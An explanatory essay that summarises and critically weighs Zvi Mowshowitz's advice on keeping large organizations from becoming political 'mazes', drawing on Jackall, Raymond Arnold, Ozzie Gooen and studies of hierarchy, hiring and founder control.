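# Zvi Mowshowitz's advice on keeping large organizations from becoming mazes

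## What a maze is and how an organization becomes one

Zvi Mowshowitz uses the word "maze" for an organization in which a manager's success depends on internal politics rather than on the work the organization exists to do. Mowshowitz writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, and the podcast Clearer Thinking (2023) introduced him as a former professional trader and game designer. Between 28 December 2019 and 6 February 2020, he published *Immoral Mazes*, a sequence of 17 essays, on his blog and on the discussion forum LessWrong. The first ten are mostly about competition and life inside mazes, and the last seven are about where mazes come from and what anyone can do about them.

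The name and many of the observations come from the sociologist Robert Jackall's *Moral Mazes* (1988), for which he interviewed managers at every level of two industrial firms and a large public relations agency. One former vice-president told him that doing right at work, unlike at home or in church, meant doing "what the guy above you wants."

Mowshowitz uses "mazedom" for the condition of being a maze, or the process of becoming one. His "maze level" is an informal measure of how far an organization has gone in that process, with no agreed scale. "Maze behavior" is conduct that wins advancement in a maze and also makes the organization more of one, such as gaming a metric, hiding an awkward record, or promoting an ally over a better candidate. When a reader asked him to define maze behavior, Mowshowitz conceded that he had not given a good definition. Another reader suggested, roughly,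 playing company politics and punishing plain speech, and he replied that this was on the right track but too narrow.

Two older ideas also matter throughout. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, because they work on improving the measure instead of what it was meant to track. Slack is enough spare time, money or freedom for a person to act on something other than immediate competitive pressure.

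### From office politics to mazedom

Mowshowitz set out his causal model in "The Road to Mazedom", posted on LessWrong on 18 January 2020. It has 37 numbered propositions, but the argument depends on about ten of them.

An organization starts to become a maze because its middle managers are hard to assess. *The tricky task of measuring managers*, by the management scholar Henry Mintzberg, who has no part in the maze debate, gives the example of a sales department that sells more than manufacturing can make. The sales manager did superbly by the department's own numbers, but the whole company was thrown into turmoil. Jackall found that large firms hardly tried to sort out such cases, and he said in an interview in the *European Management Journal* (Laroche and Jackall, 2006) that big corporations have no system for tracking credit or blame, "none whatsoever." *Moral Mazes Redux* (Jackall,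 2009) adds that rising managers can move on before their mistakes catch up with them. Someone who skimps on maintenance to make this year's figures look good rarely has to answer for it when the equipment breaks down.

Where nobody can measure performance well, people gain more from trying to get promoted than from putting effort into the work. The more someone focuses on advancement, the faster they rise, so after enough rounds of promotion, those who care most about advancement hold most of the senior posts.

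They also look for allies who will have power later, which means other people who put advancement first. Jackall saw a simple form of this in struggles for control, where the winner almost always chose colleagues from the group he had risen with. People said he felt comfortable with them. Mowshowitz thinks the alliance can form without plotting. Each manager shows, by making some personal sacrifice, that he will back this way of working, and favors others who show the same. Since people are good at spotting fakes, the surest way to convince them is to become sincere. A manager who has done this will defend the culture even when he gains nothing immediate from it.

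Meanwhile, managers discard records, and people stop believing that some managers are better than others or that the organization makes anything of value. This makes assessment even harder, which reinforces the cycle. Slack disappears too, because a manager who keeps some time for his family, or some budget for a useful but unglamorous project, loses to one who keeps neither.

In the last steps, supporters of the maze gain authority. Once they run a division, it quickly becomes a maze. If the head of the organization is among them, Mowshowitz writes, "it's all over. Probably permanently." Otherwise the change can still be reversed, but that usually takes a bold leader and so many firings that the result is a new organization under the old name. People who have adapted to the maze also doubt that any crackdown will last, and they stand to gain if it doesn't. One reader, describing a milder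 attempt from the inside, said a new chief executive had cut the hierarchy from about ten levels to eight, and it became easier to find the person who could get something done, but people comfortable with the old ways still held the culture back.

Another reader noticed that this chain doesn't explain why managers who are good at producing results don't push the maze level down. They should want clear measurement, so that others can see how good they are. The model partly explains this, since opposing maze behavior takes a great deal of time and political capital. A better explanation comes from Jackall's remark that people near the top have proven and roughly equal abilities. If the candidates are that close, none of them has much to gain from a more accurate test. The model would then be strongest for senior posts in established firms, and weaker where managers differ a lot in skill and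 the results show it.

### Adding managers one layer at a time

Raymond Arnold, a programmer who once worked at Spotify, thought the sequence relied on more assumptions than its practical point needed. In *Recursive Middle Manager Hell*, posted on 1 January 2023, he set aside the theory of competition and slack and kept the part about distance from the work.

In a company with a chief executive and one widget maker, the chief executive sees whether customers buy the product and whether the company makes money, and the widget maker sees whether the widgets come out right. Both can notice a problem and fix it.

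If one manager is then added between them, he neither makes widgets nor faces the customers, so his feedback is weaker, but he talks every day to people whose feedback is stronger. Once there are enough widget makers to need two managers side by side, the managers start talking to each other and form a culture of their own.

When an organization adds a second layer of middle management, the upper managers tell the chief executive what the lower managers told them. Each layer still deals directly with either the chief executive or the front-line workers. But the upper managers must now judge the lower ones by rough proxies, so Goodhart's law begins to apply. The lower managers want raises, and they start producing whatever makes the proxies look good.

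Once an organization has three layers of middle management, the managers in the middle layer report to managers and supervise managers, so they never talk to anyone who deals directly with the product or the customers. There is also now a proper career ladder, and the people who climb it decide how others climb. One reader's rule of thumb is that a good manager can handle about six people. By that rule, two middle layers can cover up to 216 workers, so an organization would need a third while it was still fairly small.

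Arnold then describes how the culture changes over successive generations of staff. The first managers chase proxies, partly by accident. Their successors join a company where people already earn credit by doing things that look valuable. The next group works out that pretending to do such things is enough. Eventually nobody thinks of it as pretending, and a slide deck about a project's results becomes a token that managers trade for loyalty and favors. Arnold presents each stage as a separate hypothesis and thinks all of them probably happen at least sometimes.

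His anecdotes are more modest than the theory. A friend at a company of about 500 people had a manager who distorted the team's numbers and sometimes lied outright. She waited months before raising it with his superior, who was too busy to act. At Spotify, Arnold was building a tool to set up new employees' software and permissions when he learned that another office was building an overlapping one. He was startled by how readily he found reasons to keep his own project. He and his counterpart in the other office both carried on for about another year, and neither tool was ever quite finished. Neither man was a schemer, but people are poor at telling real work from work they have convinced themselves is real. If a chief executive asks the staff to stop exaggerating, they will therefore sincerely agree but change very little.

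### Delay and replacement

Three days after the causal model, Mowshowitz posted "How Doomed are Large Organizations?" He argues that a determined leader, usually the founder, can slow the process, sometimes by a lot, but that in a large enough organization every known strategy is "only a holding action." People learn to appear to meet whatever standard the leader rewards. If the leader punishes deception, deceivers learn to look honest.

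In Mowshowitz's model, maze behavior makes an organization less effective and so more likely to fail. New organizations, which usually start with much lower maze levels, then take over its work. He regards this turnover as the main way maze levels ever decline. A remedy within a firm therefore only has to give the firm more good years to succeed, while reducing maze levels across society depends on whether failing organizations are allowed to fail.

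Turnover among the largest firms is slow. A commenter on *Quick Thoughts on Immoral Mazes*, a response to the sequence, looked up the 30 companies then in the Dow Jones index of large American firms and found that 19 dated from before 1975 and 11 from after. Founding dates don't measure maze levels, but if the solution to mazes is for new firms to replace them, that takes decades among firms this large.

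### Why the market does not simply remove mazes

Several readers thought competition should discourage mazes, not encourage them as the model claims, because rivals should be able to undercut a company that wastes money. One reader pointed to restaurants, which compete fiercely and are rarely mazes, and suggested that companies like Google and Microsoft can survive internal politics because patents and copyright protect their profits. On this view, less competition would make the politics worse, since it leaves more money for managers to fight over.

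Mowshowitz replied that the damaging competition is between people inside a firm, and that he had never proposed less competition between firms. In textbook perfect competition, firms compete until their profits fall to zero, and any that would do worse can leave. When competitors would lose too much by leaving, they stay and keep losing, which he calls super-perfect competition. He thinks middle managers are in this position because there are too many of them for the promotions available, everyone above a certain grade is assumed to be equally able, and much of what they have built up (rank, connections, knowledge of the firm) is worth nothing elsewhere.

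This clears up the misunderstanding and explains why managers inside a profitable firm might ruin one another, but it doesn't answer the other half of the objection, which is why the firm stays profitable. To explain that, Mowshowitz also needs the claims that mazes prefer to deal with other mazes and that law and custom come to favor mazes as they spread. He agrees with his critics that mazes fail more often when the organizations around them are healthy, so much of the disagreement is about how quickly they fail. One reader who had written that nobody fools the market for very long retracted the claim after some discussion, reasoning that market discipline may be too slow to prevent mazes or break them up.

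Leaving may also be easier than the model assumes. *Quick Thoughts on Immoral Mazes* notes that Americans now change employers far more often than the company men of the 1950s did, which should make a bad workplace easier to escape. But changing jobs often may also help managers leave their mistakes behind. Nobody in that exchange could tell which effect is larger.

### How good the evidence is

Jackall's fieldwork is the best available evidence, but it is narrow. He studied upper-middle managers in the 1980s, mainly at a textile company, a public relations firm and a chemical company owned by a conglomerate. He also gathered material at 36 other corporations that refused him full access, and made case studies of 18 whistleblowers in 13 organizations, some of them governmental. In 2006, Laroche asked him about the flatter, decentralized companies that had since come into fashion. Jackall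 said he had done no extensive fieldwork in them, but conversations with people who worked there led him to suspect that personal ties mattered even more. His evidence makes it hard to doubt that mazes exist, but it can't show how common they are. Jackall was studying how bureaucracy shapes people's moral sense, so the step-by-step descent into mazedom is largely Mowshowitz's own addition.

Some readers of the essays repeated a claim that a company in Jackall's book had 25 levels. One reader calculated that a reporting chain that deep would need 33 million employees even if each manager had only two subordinates, so the figure makes more sense as a count of pay grades.

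Some readers offered counterexamples. One knew people at General Motors, IBM and the US Navy, and reported politics there but also real production and rewarding work. A senior engineer with long experience at one of the largest technology companies found some divisions much worse than others, and thought the maze picture assumed too much uniformity. Another reader had worked at a defense contractor with about 2,000 employees, where the law required staff to match every hour of engineering to a specific source of revenue, and project managers quickly noticed when someone billed hours without getting much done. A commenter on *Quick Thoughts on Immoral Mazes* guessed that the big technology firms were 50 to 80 percent as maze-like as corporations in general.

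Mowshowitz gave three reasons to discount such reports. People who read long essays about clear thinking tend to avoid mazes, people who disagree are more likely to comment, and people inside a maze often don't notice it. His own estimates of how maze-like several of his past employers were rose sharply in the months after he left. The first two reasons are fair points about a skewed sample. The third is more of a problem, because it could be used to dismiss anyone who says their workplace is fine. He did accept that the comments as a whole were not much evidence either way.

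His further claim that mazes are spreading has weaker support. *Quick Thoughts on Immoral Mazes* counters that the company man has declined, startups have risen and many conglomerates have broken up. A commenter replied that managers once rose from the shop floor and remembered the work, whereas many now arrive with business degrees and carry their habits from firm to firm. Both accounts are plausible, and neither side had data that could settle the question.

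Arnold calls the arguments "pretty abstract and handwavy". He thinks they are good enough to make the idea a serious hypothesis, but that people can reasonably go on trusting their own broader experience of organizations. He says readers could fairly ask for empirical work on how reliably these problems appear and how large the effect is, and that this may deserve serious research time. But he thinks the data would have to address doubts that someone actually has, so he asked people who run companies what evidence they would find compelling.

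## Size, layers, hiring and culture

Mowshowitz's short essay "Protecting Large Projects Against Mazedom" lists nine solutions for people who still need a large organization, and he warns that they involve "real tradeoffs with real sacrifice." In "How Doomed are Large Organizations?" he adds that he has seen people run organizations along these lines and that it helps a lot, but he doesn't name any of them. One reader asked for examples of large, stable organizations that had resisted, and called the case "just unconvincing words" without them. The advice therefore rests mostly on argument, plus some research on hierarchy and hiring that wasn't about mazes.

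### Whether to grow, and what to spin off

Mowshowitz tells leaders to do fewer things and stay smaller than they otherwise would, because each new product, priority or employee adds a greater burden as the group grows, and changing anything already there gets harder too. Since a leader could always drop one item to make room for another, every existing item is as much of a burden as the latest one. A side project that was a small burden when the firm had 20 people is no longer small at 500, even if the project hasn't changed. He compares this to technical debt, the shortcuts in software that make later work harder, because problems with complexity and culture also appear long after the decisions that caused them.

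A company that stays small loses some business, but Mowshowitz thinks its owners can reasonably forgo that money, pay out the profits and let somebody else do the next thing. He calls the fear of bigger rivals overblown, though he accepts that in some markets a firm must grow to survive. He thinks any part of a company that can operate alone should usually do so, and that a promising product that doesn't fit the existing culture may belong in a new company. He admits that splitting up this way adds friction and makes some work impossible to coordinate.

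Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, at first disliked both this advice and the advice to start again periodically, because he had no idea how he could succeed that way. After learning much of it the hard way, he wrote that following it generally makes it easier to succeed at anything. He endorses the practical advice more than the theory, because he thinks the sequence as a whole doesn't hold together.

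There is some evidence that doing fewer kinds of work reduces the need for managers. In *The Growth of Hierarchy in Organizations*, Lawrence and Poliquin (2023) followed more than 3 million firms founded in Brazil between 2003 and 2014 and recorded when each first hired a manager after its founding. They used the number of distinct occupations in a firm to measure how varied its knowledge was. Among firms of the same size, those with more occupations were more likely to add a first layer of management. The link was weaker where employees' tasks overlapped or where they had worked together before. This supports the advice to do fewer things more directly than the advice to be smaller. But most of these firms were tiny, and even those that lasted ten years had a median of four employees, so the finding is about hiring a first manager rather than adding layers to a large organization.

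A firm that does less also has to buy more from others. One reader warned that dealings between organizations bring coordination problems like those inside a maze, and possibly worse. According to another comment, contracting work out usually adds at least one level of management.

Ozzie Gooen, who runs a two-person research group called QURI, made a fuller case in "Downsides of Small Organizations in EA" (2023). EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and much of its work happens in tiny nonprofits that share a few funders. Gooen says a large organization can move people quickly. He says Amazon built the first version of Prime in under two months largely because Jeff Bezos could reassign the right staff. Nobody has that authority over a cluster of small nonprofits, and an employee who wants to try another team often has to resign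 and apply, which can take two to six months or more. Each group must also find its own accountants and board, and board members usually treat the role as a minor side project.

Gooen doubts that small organizations get rid of middle management. He thinks they turn it into many boards and funders, who have the same hard job of coordinating people. This is a serious problem for the advice to spin things off, because a part-time board member or a funder with many applications to review may see less of the work than a manager in the same office, and must judge it by even rougher proxies.

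Gooen's financial comparison is weaker. He notes that all the companies backed by the startup investor Y Combinator since 2005 were worth a combined $600 billion, while Apple alone had grown from $30 billion to $2.7 trillion. But Apple was the most successful of the large firms of 2005, and it is easy to pick the winner in hindsight. A commenter replied that founders work far harder for an organization that feels like their own. Gooen agreed that this depends on the alternative, and thought he could do well inside a larger organization that gave him enough freedom.

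Other readers thought larger organizations beat smaller ones even when their size makes them mazes. One wrote that the armies of the Second World War were all fairly maze-like, but that a smaller army wouldn't have fought better. Another guessed that an organization's power might grow only with the square root of its headcount. On that guess, a firm of 1,296 people has a power of 36, while six firms of 216 have about 15 each, or 88 in total. Splitting up would then help with work that separate groups can do side by side, but would be a mistake where one organization has to beat another or build something too complex for a small one. Mowshowitz himself calls the advantages of large organizations "a really big deal".

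### How many layers to add

Mowshowitz thinks every level of hierarchy makes an organization worse, and that the first five make it dramatically worse. He advises people to think hard before having a boss, harder before letting a boss report to a boss, and harder still before adding a fourth or fifth level. He doesn't believe an organization can be completely flat, since somebody is always in charge in a crisis. But the less people feel the boss's presence in ordinary work, the more direct reports each boss can have, and the fewer levels the organization needs.

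A manager's span of control is the number of people who report directly to them. A firm with 1,296 workers and a span of six needs 216 first-line managers, 36 managers above them, six above those, and one head. That makes 259 managers in four levels. The table compares this with other spans, and with six separate firms of 216 workers each. The last column counts managers who neither supervise workers nor report to the head. In Arnold's account, these are the managers most cut off from the work.

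| Arrangement | Management levels | Managers | Managers cut off from both ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm, span of 3 | 7 | 649 | 214 |
| One firm, span of 6 | 4 | 259 | 36 |
| One firm, span of 12 | 3 | 118 | 0 |
| Six firms, span of 6 | 3 in each | 258 in total | 0 |

Splitting the firm removes one level but saves only one manager, and it creates up to 15 pairwise relationships between the new firms. It also eliminates the 36 most isolated posts. Doubling the number of people who report to each manager eliminates those posts too, but it requires fewer than half as many managers and creates no new boundaries between firms. If managers can handle the extra reports, a leader who wants less hierarchy should try this before breaking up the firm.

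Readers disagreed about how many people a manager can handle. One defended the rule of thumb of six, saying that people and projects get lost beyond that. Another said the average was around three in the upper-middle ranks where he worked. In an earlier job he had supervised eight committed people while still spending most of his time on the work itself, and he thought 12 to 15 would have been tricky but achievable. Managers just above production staff commonly supervise 50 or more. If committed people need less supervision, having many people under each manager is partly a result of a healthy culture, and will be hardest to introduce in a firm that is already a maze.

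Spans are widening anyway. The average manager had 12.1 direct reports in 2025, up from 10.9 in 2024, according to Gallup research cited by the trade magazine EmEx. Fortune (2026) suggests that AI tools for drafting messages, combining team data and coordinating schedules could help a well-supported boss lead a dozen people better than a distracted one leads six. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* offers some support for this. Firms that adopted shared software for managing work then hired fewer managers per nonmanager than firms that didn't, apparently because their staff needed less supervision. But cutting managers can push their work up to senior executives. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy Korn Ferry, 41 percent of employees said their organizations had trimmed management layers, and Fortune describes senior executives taking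 over operational tasks and losing time for strategy.

A commenter with more than ten years in middle management explained why that work doesn't disappear. Suppose the people who make a widget want it blue because blue is easier, marketing wants it red because red sells, and logistics wants it smaller so that it stacks. None of those teams can weigh all three considerations, and the chief executive shouldn't spend time on the decision. Middle managers have to make it, and at least two of the teams will probably think the managers are clueless.

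Saerom Lee, a management professor at Wharton, reached a similar view in "The Myth of the Flat Startup" (2022), a study of new companies. According to the school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, he found that the most successful companies that began flat usually started adding managers at about 20 or 30 employees. Without managers, staff can explore endlessly and take on projects they can't finish. Office politics can also flourish without a hierarchy, as staff fight over the best projects and men, who are usually the majority, tend to gain influence and secure the promising ones.

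Lee also sees a drawback, since managers have to limit creative freedom and some early employees joined because the company was flat. His finding conflicts most with Mowshowitz's warning about the first level or two and is barely relevant to the fifth. It also doesn't prove that managers caused the success, because companies that are doing well can more easily afford them. But it does suggest that advertising a flat structure can do harm. In a related experiment with 8,000 job candidates, Lee and his co-authors found that advertising one reduced female representation among applicants by 25 percent.

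Evidence from much larger firms is also hard to square with Mowshowitz's idea that each layer of hierarchy does great damage. In *Corporate Hierarchy*, Ewens and Giroud used the online résumés of 7 million employees to estimate the layers in more than 3,100 US public companies, and found an average of ten. Companies with more layers had higher administrative costs but also better operating performance. This could be partly because successful firms tend to grow and add layers, and the worst mazes may already have failed. Other results fit his view better. More hierarchical firms produced more patents but not better ones, and flatter firms coped better with the shock of Covid-19. Tall hierarchies may work well enough in steady conditions but badly when something unexpected happens.

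### Whom to hire

Mowshowitz thinks the fastest way to raise maze levels is to hire someone who already behaves in the ways mazes reward. One bad hire in the wrong place can be fatal, especially if that person can hire others. He wants leaders to look closely at applicants' motives and instincts, then spend a long time teaching the people they hire how the organization works. This means growing slowly, since newcomers can only learn a culture from people who already have it.

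The Brazilian finding suggests that hiring people who have worked together before may reduce the need for managers, but political managers also bring in allies this way.

Relying on a leader to judge people's motives also assumes that the leader judges them well. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2017), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied what happened when managers overruled a test. The 15 firms in the study were hiring for simple service jobs, similar to call center work or data entry. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and responses to job scenarios, and an algorithm gave each a green, yellow or red score. Managers saw the score but could still hire whom they liked. The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare employees hired with and without it. Those hired with it stayed just over 25 percent longer,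 in a job where the median worker lasted 99 days.

The researchers then counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over someone with a better score. On average, managers made 22 percent of the exceptions open to them. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, his hires stayed about 6 percent less time, whereas they should have stayed longer if managers were spotting something the test missed. The hires weren't noticeably more productive either, according to output records for 62,427 workers at six of the firms. The data didn't include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have occurred because green applicants turned the job down. But the result held when the researchers included only cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs.

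This is good evidence against trusting a recruiter's hunches when hiring for routine jobs, but it applies less well to the middle managers Mowshowitz worries about. The employees in the study worked alone on a single task, and the recruiters generally didn't supervise them afterwards. Most importantly, the testing company could check its questions against later performance, and there is no comparably clear measure of a middle manager's performance. Hoffman and colleagues say that private judgment may be worth more in skilled and complex jobs, and they cite research where it was. A firm could sensibly use tests to hire for jobs with countable output and still rely on judgment to choose managers.

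### Whom to promote and whom to fire

Promotion matters almost as much as hiring, and Mowshowitz warns against basing it on "objective criteria" and hard numbers. If a manager's colleagues can influence his numbers, he needs their favor, and promotion becomes political. If they can't, he has no reason to care about them, and cooperation suffers. Either way, he works to improve the number rather than what it is meant to measure, as Goodhart's law predicts. Mowshowitz doesn't offer a replacement, saying only that a way of evaluating people that resisted politics would be "a giant leg up".

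One reader thought it dangerous to give up criteria when money and careers are at stake. If a bad decision followed a rule, the boss can change the rule instead of firing the person who applied it. Even badly flawed rules also help avoid or defeat lawsuits from people who were turned down or dismissed, because few outsiders know enough to spot the flaws. A second reader replied that trust makes it less necessary to protect decision-makers in this way, but agreed about lawsuits, especially as an organization grows. He suggested looking for ways to let people select themselves. For example, the shoe retailer Zappos once offered new staff $2,000 to leave.

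Discretion also risks favoritism. In the power struggles Jackall describes, the winners used it to promote people from their own circle. Mowshowitz's advice therefore works only while the people making the judgments are free of maze behavior. Once they aren't, a crude rule may do less harm than their judgment, and a leader several layers above them may not know that this has happened.

Some controls are worth keeping. *Is This Really Kneaded?* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which a company removed checklists from some of its stores. Removal helped only in stores where regional managers had predicted it would. The benefits were associated with greater trust and commitment among employees, and didn't seem to come from time saved. The firm later dropped one checklist as demeaning but kept another that helped coordinate production. This fits Mowshowitz's suspicion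 of controls, but it also shows that managers above the shop floor knew something useful about it.

He is much stricter about dismissal. He thinks anyone who does anything intended to deceive, or who games a metric at the expense of real results, should be fired automatically. One reader objected that bad culture is usually more to blame than bad people, and that a leader with the power to keep people out can also teach them a better way. Another was less hopeful about teaching people who had been willing to deceive, since they may learn to deceive better.

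Proving intent is the harder problem. A rule against deliberate deception wouldn't have applied to Arnold or his counterpart at Spotify, because both sincerely believed in their overlapping projects. Strict enforcement would catch clumsy liars but miss sincere people, who are the maze's most reliable defenders in Mowshowitz's model.

### How to defend the culture

Mowshowitz considers culture the most important item on his list. Defending it requires a leader who puts it ahead of growth and short-term results. Defending it also takes attention. The organization has fewer people, some of them spend their time defending the culture, and everyone else has to keep its defense in mind.

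Even then, the leader faces what Mowshowitz calls the Goodhart trap. The organization has to reward and approve of something, and a large one can hardly avoid spelling out what. If the leader wants people who happily embrace the company's values, everyone is constantly tested for happiness and enthusiasm. People then pretend to have both, and even those who really are happy put on a show. If the leader punishes pretending, people pretend to be the kind of person who would never pretend.

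Mowshowitz thinks enforcing a culture is usually far less destructive than an ordinary maze, and that a leader who chooses targets well does much better than one who gives up. But he expects the organization to end up in a similar place, only later, so he prefers careful hiring to enforcement. People who already share the values can be themselves, at least until the organization makes a hiring mistake.

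Mowshowitz guesses that an organization larger than about Dunbar's number will fail to enforce its culture in the medium term unless the culture outside the organization supports it. Dunbar's number, usually given as 150, is the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's estimate of how many stable relationships one person can maintain. In a larger group, people increasingly have to judge colleagues they don't know.

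That limit is much tighter than his advice on layers suggests. Each of the six firms in the earlier example has 259 people, including managers, so all six are too big. Keeping every firm under 150 would take 11 firms, with up to 55 pairwise relationships between them. That is impractical for many kinds of work, and a leader who accepts the guess has to plan for the culture to decay eventually.

One reader proposed aiming for something real that outsiders can measure, such as cutting shipping costs or making a more durable mosquito net, because that is harder to fake. This helps as long as the people in charge care about the result. Another reader had a friend at an Army laboratory whose superiors asked how he would use nanotechnology in infrared sensors. He explained that it made no sense because infrared wavelengths are far too long, but they ordered him to use it anyway. A failed experiment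 that had grown useless nanostructures was eventually published as nanotechnology work.

A teacher described a more encouraging case, an underfunded school in a violent neighborhood, with a building that was falling apart. She said it had a better culture than most schools where she had taught, and she thought it taught students more effectively than much richer ones. The principal hired unusual people who cared deeply about teaching, and encouraged odd methods if they seemed to work. The teacher argued that a personal philosophy of teaching is hard to fake. But the culture depended heavily on the principal, who defied the school district so often that his staff worried he would lose his job.

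### When to start again

Mowshowitz believes that good management only delays mazedom, so his last piece of advice is to start again periodically. He says a leader should at least clean house from time to time, but doubts that this is enough for long, and thinks people need to build new corporations, schools and governments every so often. How often depends on the case. He gives no test for when to start again, and the maze level is too informal a measure to serve as one.

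Gooen's essay shows why small organizations may put off closing. Closing a nonprofit that has a single mission means laying off the whole team, so its leaders become very good at finding reasons to continue. If funding runs out, they may spend months applying elsewhere, and some groups survive as shells with very little money. A larger organization can end a failing project quickly and move its best people to other work, but the staff stay in the same hierarchy and keep the habits they learned there. A new organization can leave those habits behind only if its founders choose carefully which old colleagues to bring.

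## Ownership, funding and law

Mowshowitz thinks the leader who makes resisting mazedom a top priority is usually the founder, and that losing the founder often causes the maze level to rise rapidly.

### Founder control

A founder who controls an organization has the power to set its policy and culture, and is hard to remove. They can turn down a big customer, or fire a high-earning manager who games the numbers, without first persuading a board. A successor often lacks that freedom, and may have reached the top by climbing a hierarchy, which in Mowshowitz's model selects for people who put advancement first.

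The same model implies that founder control is risky because it depends on one person. Mowshowitz thinks an organization probably can't be saved once its head believes in mazes, and founder control makes a bad head as hard to remove as a good one. Founder control also ends when the founder leaves or dies. In his 2023 interview with Clearer Thinking, Mowshowitz said that very careful people at the top can slow the process for a while, but "eventually they get replaced."

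*Quick Thoughts on Immoral Mazes* contrasts Mowshowitz's view with that of *The Dictator's Handbook*, by the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith. In their model, the depth of the hierarchy matters much less than how many people the leader must answer to. A president can run a deep bureaucracy and still govern fairly well, because voters can vote him out. If that is right, founder control removes the main safeguard.

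A founder may also be able to change a company's direction without keeping politics out of its ranks. One commenter on LessWrong argued that Facebook is a maze for its typical employee, but that Mark Zuckerberg had enough authority to turn it towards the "metaverse" anyway. Another replied that the founder still acts on information supplied through the maze. According to *the founder mode tradeoff*, an essay in the software engineer Kent Beck's newsletter, founders know a little about the whole business and can make changes nobody else would consider, but each time they overrule their staff, they damage the organization's ability to make the next decision well. They then have to step in more often, just as the decisions become more numerous and complicated.

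*Are Founder CEOs Good Managers?* (Bennett, Lawrence and Sadun, 2017) found that firms owned and run by their founders scored lower on management than other firms. It used 13,436 survey results from manufacturing firms in 32 countries. Interviewers scored each firm from 1 to 5 on 18 practices, such as tracking performance, setting targets and promoting people on merit. Founder-run firms averaged 2.52, compared with 2.95 for all others. Within countries, the gap was 0.41 of a standard deviation, which fell to 0.14 after adjusting for industry, size, age, staff education and other differences. Founder-run firms were also 9.4 percent less productive, selling less than similar firms with the same labor, materials and capital.

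Some firms took part more than once, so the researchers could see what happened after a change of ownership. Scores rose in the 167 firms that had started out under a founder, but barely changed in 738 others that changed hands. Scores rose most where the founder remained the main owner and gave the top job to an outsider.

Mowshowitz could fairly object that firms score points on this survey for the targets and tracking he distrusts, so a firm could score well and still be a maze. But the productivity gap doesn't depend on the scoring. Bennett and colleagues also suggest that some founders avoid formal methods because these would get in the way of pet projects or of hiring friends and relatives, which is close to the favoritism Mowshowitz wants founders to prevent. The results are correlations, so they don't prove that founders cause the gap, but they do suggest that a founder could keep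 ownership and give up daily management. An outside manager may bring habits from a maze, but an owner can at least fire him.

Evidence from the stock market is more favorable to founders, at least at first. Some companies, called dual-class, go public with two classes of shares and give the founder the class with more votes. If a founder's shares have ten votes each and everyone else's have one, a founder who owns 10 percent of the company casts about 53 percent of the votes. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2022), in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, compared dual-class US companies with similar single-class ones from 1980 to 2019. They used Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets. At the end of the year in which they went public, dual-class companies had a Q 14 percent higher on average. The premium was larger where a founder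 still held a top post, and this extra premium was concentrated among younger founders. The dual-class premium then faded, and after about seven to nine years these companies traded at a discount.

One likely reason is that founders sell shares but keep their votes, so they bear less and less of the cost of their decisions. Companies where the gap between founders' votes and shareholdings widened lost value relatively sharply. Only about 20 percent of dual-class companies moved to a single class within ten years. Cremers and colleagues therefore see merit in letting outside shareholders vote on whether to keep the arrangement seven years after a company goes public. They also warn that investors may tolerate dual-class shares at companies they already value highly, in which case the shares didn't create the premium.

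Share prices don't measure maze levels, and Mowshowitz would be unlikely to want shareholders to judge them, since he thinks public markets push companies towards maze behavior. Still, the pattern is more consistent with founder control protecting a company while it is young than with founder control protecting it permanently.

### Giving people a stake

Skin in the game is a personal stake in the results of one's decisions, through ownership, pay or lasting responsibility. Mowshowitz wants workers and managers to have as much of it as possible, but growth makes this harder because more people have to share the same equity. If ten people own a firm equally and one of them wastes $1 million to look good, it costs that person $100,000. In a firm owned equally by 1,296 workers and 259 managers, the same waste costs the person responsible about $640, which a promotion would easily make up for.

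He suggests two partial substitutes. A leader can separate one unit's results from the rest and give the people in that unit a stake in them. A leader can also keep people in charge of the same area for a long time, which directly addresses Jackall's finding that managers move on before they face the consequences of their mistakes.

A reader offered McDonald's as an example of the first. He had heard that, according to the journalist Megan McArdle, the company franchises its restaurants because a manager who owns the restaurant has much more reason to run it well than a mid-level employee of the corporation. He had previously assumed that franchising was mostly a way to avoid the legal rules for a single organization, for instance to make it harder for workers to unionize. Both explanations could be true.

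The example works because a restaurant has its own customers, costs and profits. But an owner beside a highway might still skimp on cleaning, because travelers may never return to that restaurant anyway and will blame the brand for a bad meal, so the company still needs inspectors. Most middle managers have no separate business to own. In Mintzberg's example of a sales department that outsold the factory, a stake in sales would have made the problem worse. Local stakes therefore help least with the jobs that worry Mowshowitz most, unless a firm can redefine those jobs so that one person is responsible for the whole result.

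Soul in the game means caring about the mission for its own sake. Unlike equity, it isn't diluted when more people share it. Mowshowitz advises leaders to choose a mission people can care about, keep it from drifting, and let people work on what they are passionate about. He prefers loyalty to the mission over loyalty to the organization. But someone who already has a mission can't swap it for a more inspiring one, and if a leader rewards passion, people will soon display it whether or not they feel it. A contract can grant ownership but not soul, which depends on the same judgments about people that make hiring so difficult.

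### Whose money to take

Mowshowitz also advises organizations to do business with and raise money from non-mazes where they can. Mazes reward maze behavior in their partners and make it seem natural. For example, a supplier whose biggest customer wants elaborate reports will hire people who are good at writing them, and those people will then influence the supplier's decisions.

One reader agreed in principle but pointed out that organizations with huge budgets are usually mazes. They can also be easier customers, because they ask for compliance and paperwork rather than results. Turning them down may leave a firm with less money and harder work.

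Mowshowitz's company MetaMed, which searched the medical literature for ways to help individual patients, shows how costly it can be to ignore what funders want. He told the Clearer Thinking podcast that because MetaMed charged for its reports and tried to pay its bills, investors judged it as a different kind of company at a different stage. He thinks that if it had given the reports away to show a growing number of users, it would almost certainly have made the money back 10 to 100 times over. He compares successive rounds of investors to layers of management, since each round tries to guess what will impress the next. The podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg, knew an investor who only funded founders who said their whole lives had led up to their startup, even though the investor admitted that lives don't really work that way.

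Avoiding such funders is only practical if others exist, and that is the gap Mowshowitz's most ambitious proposal is meant to fill.

### The full alternative stack

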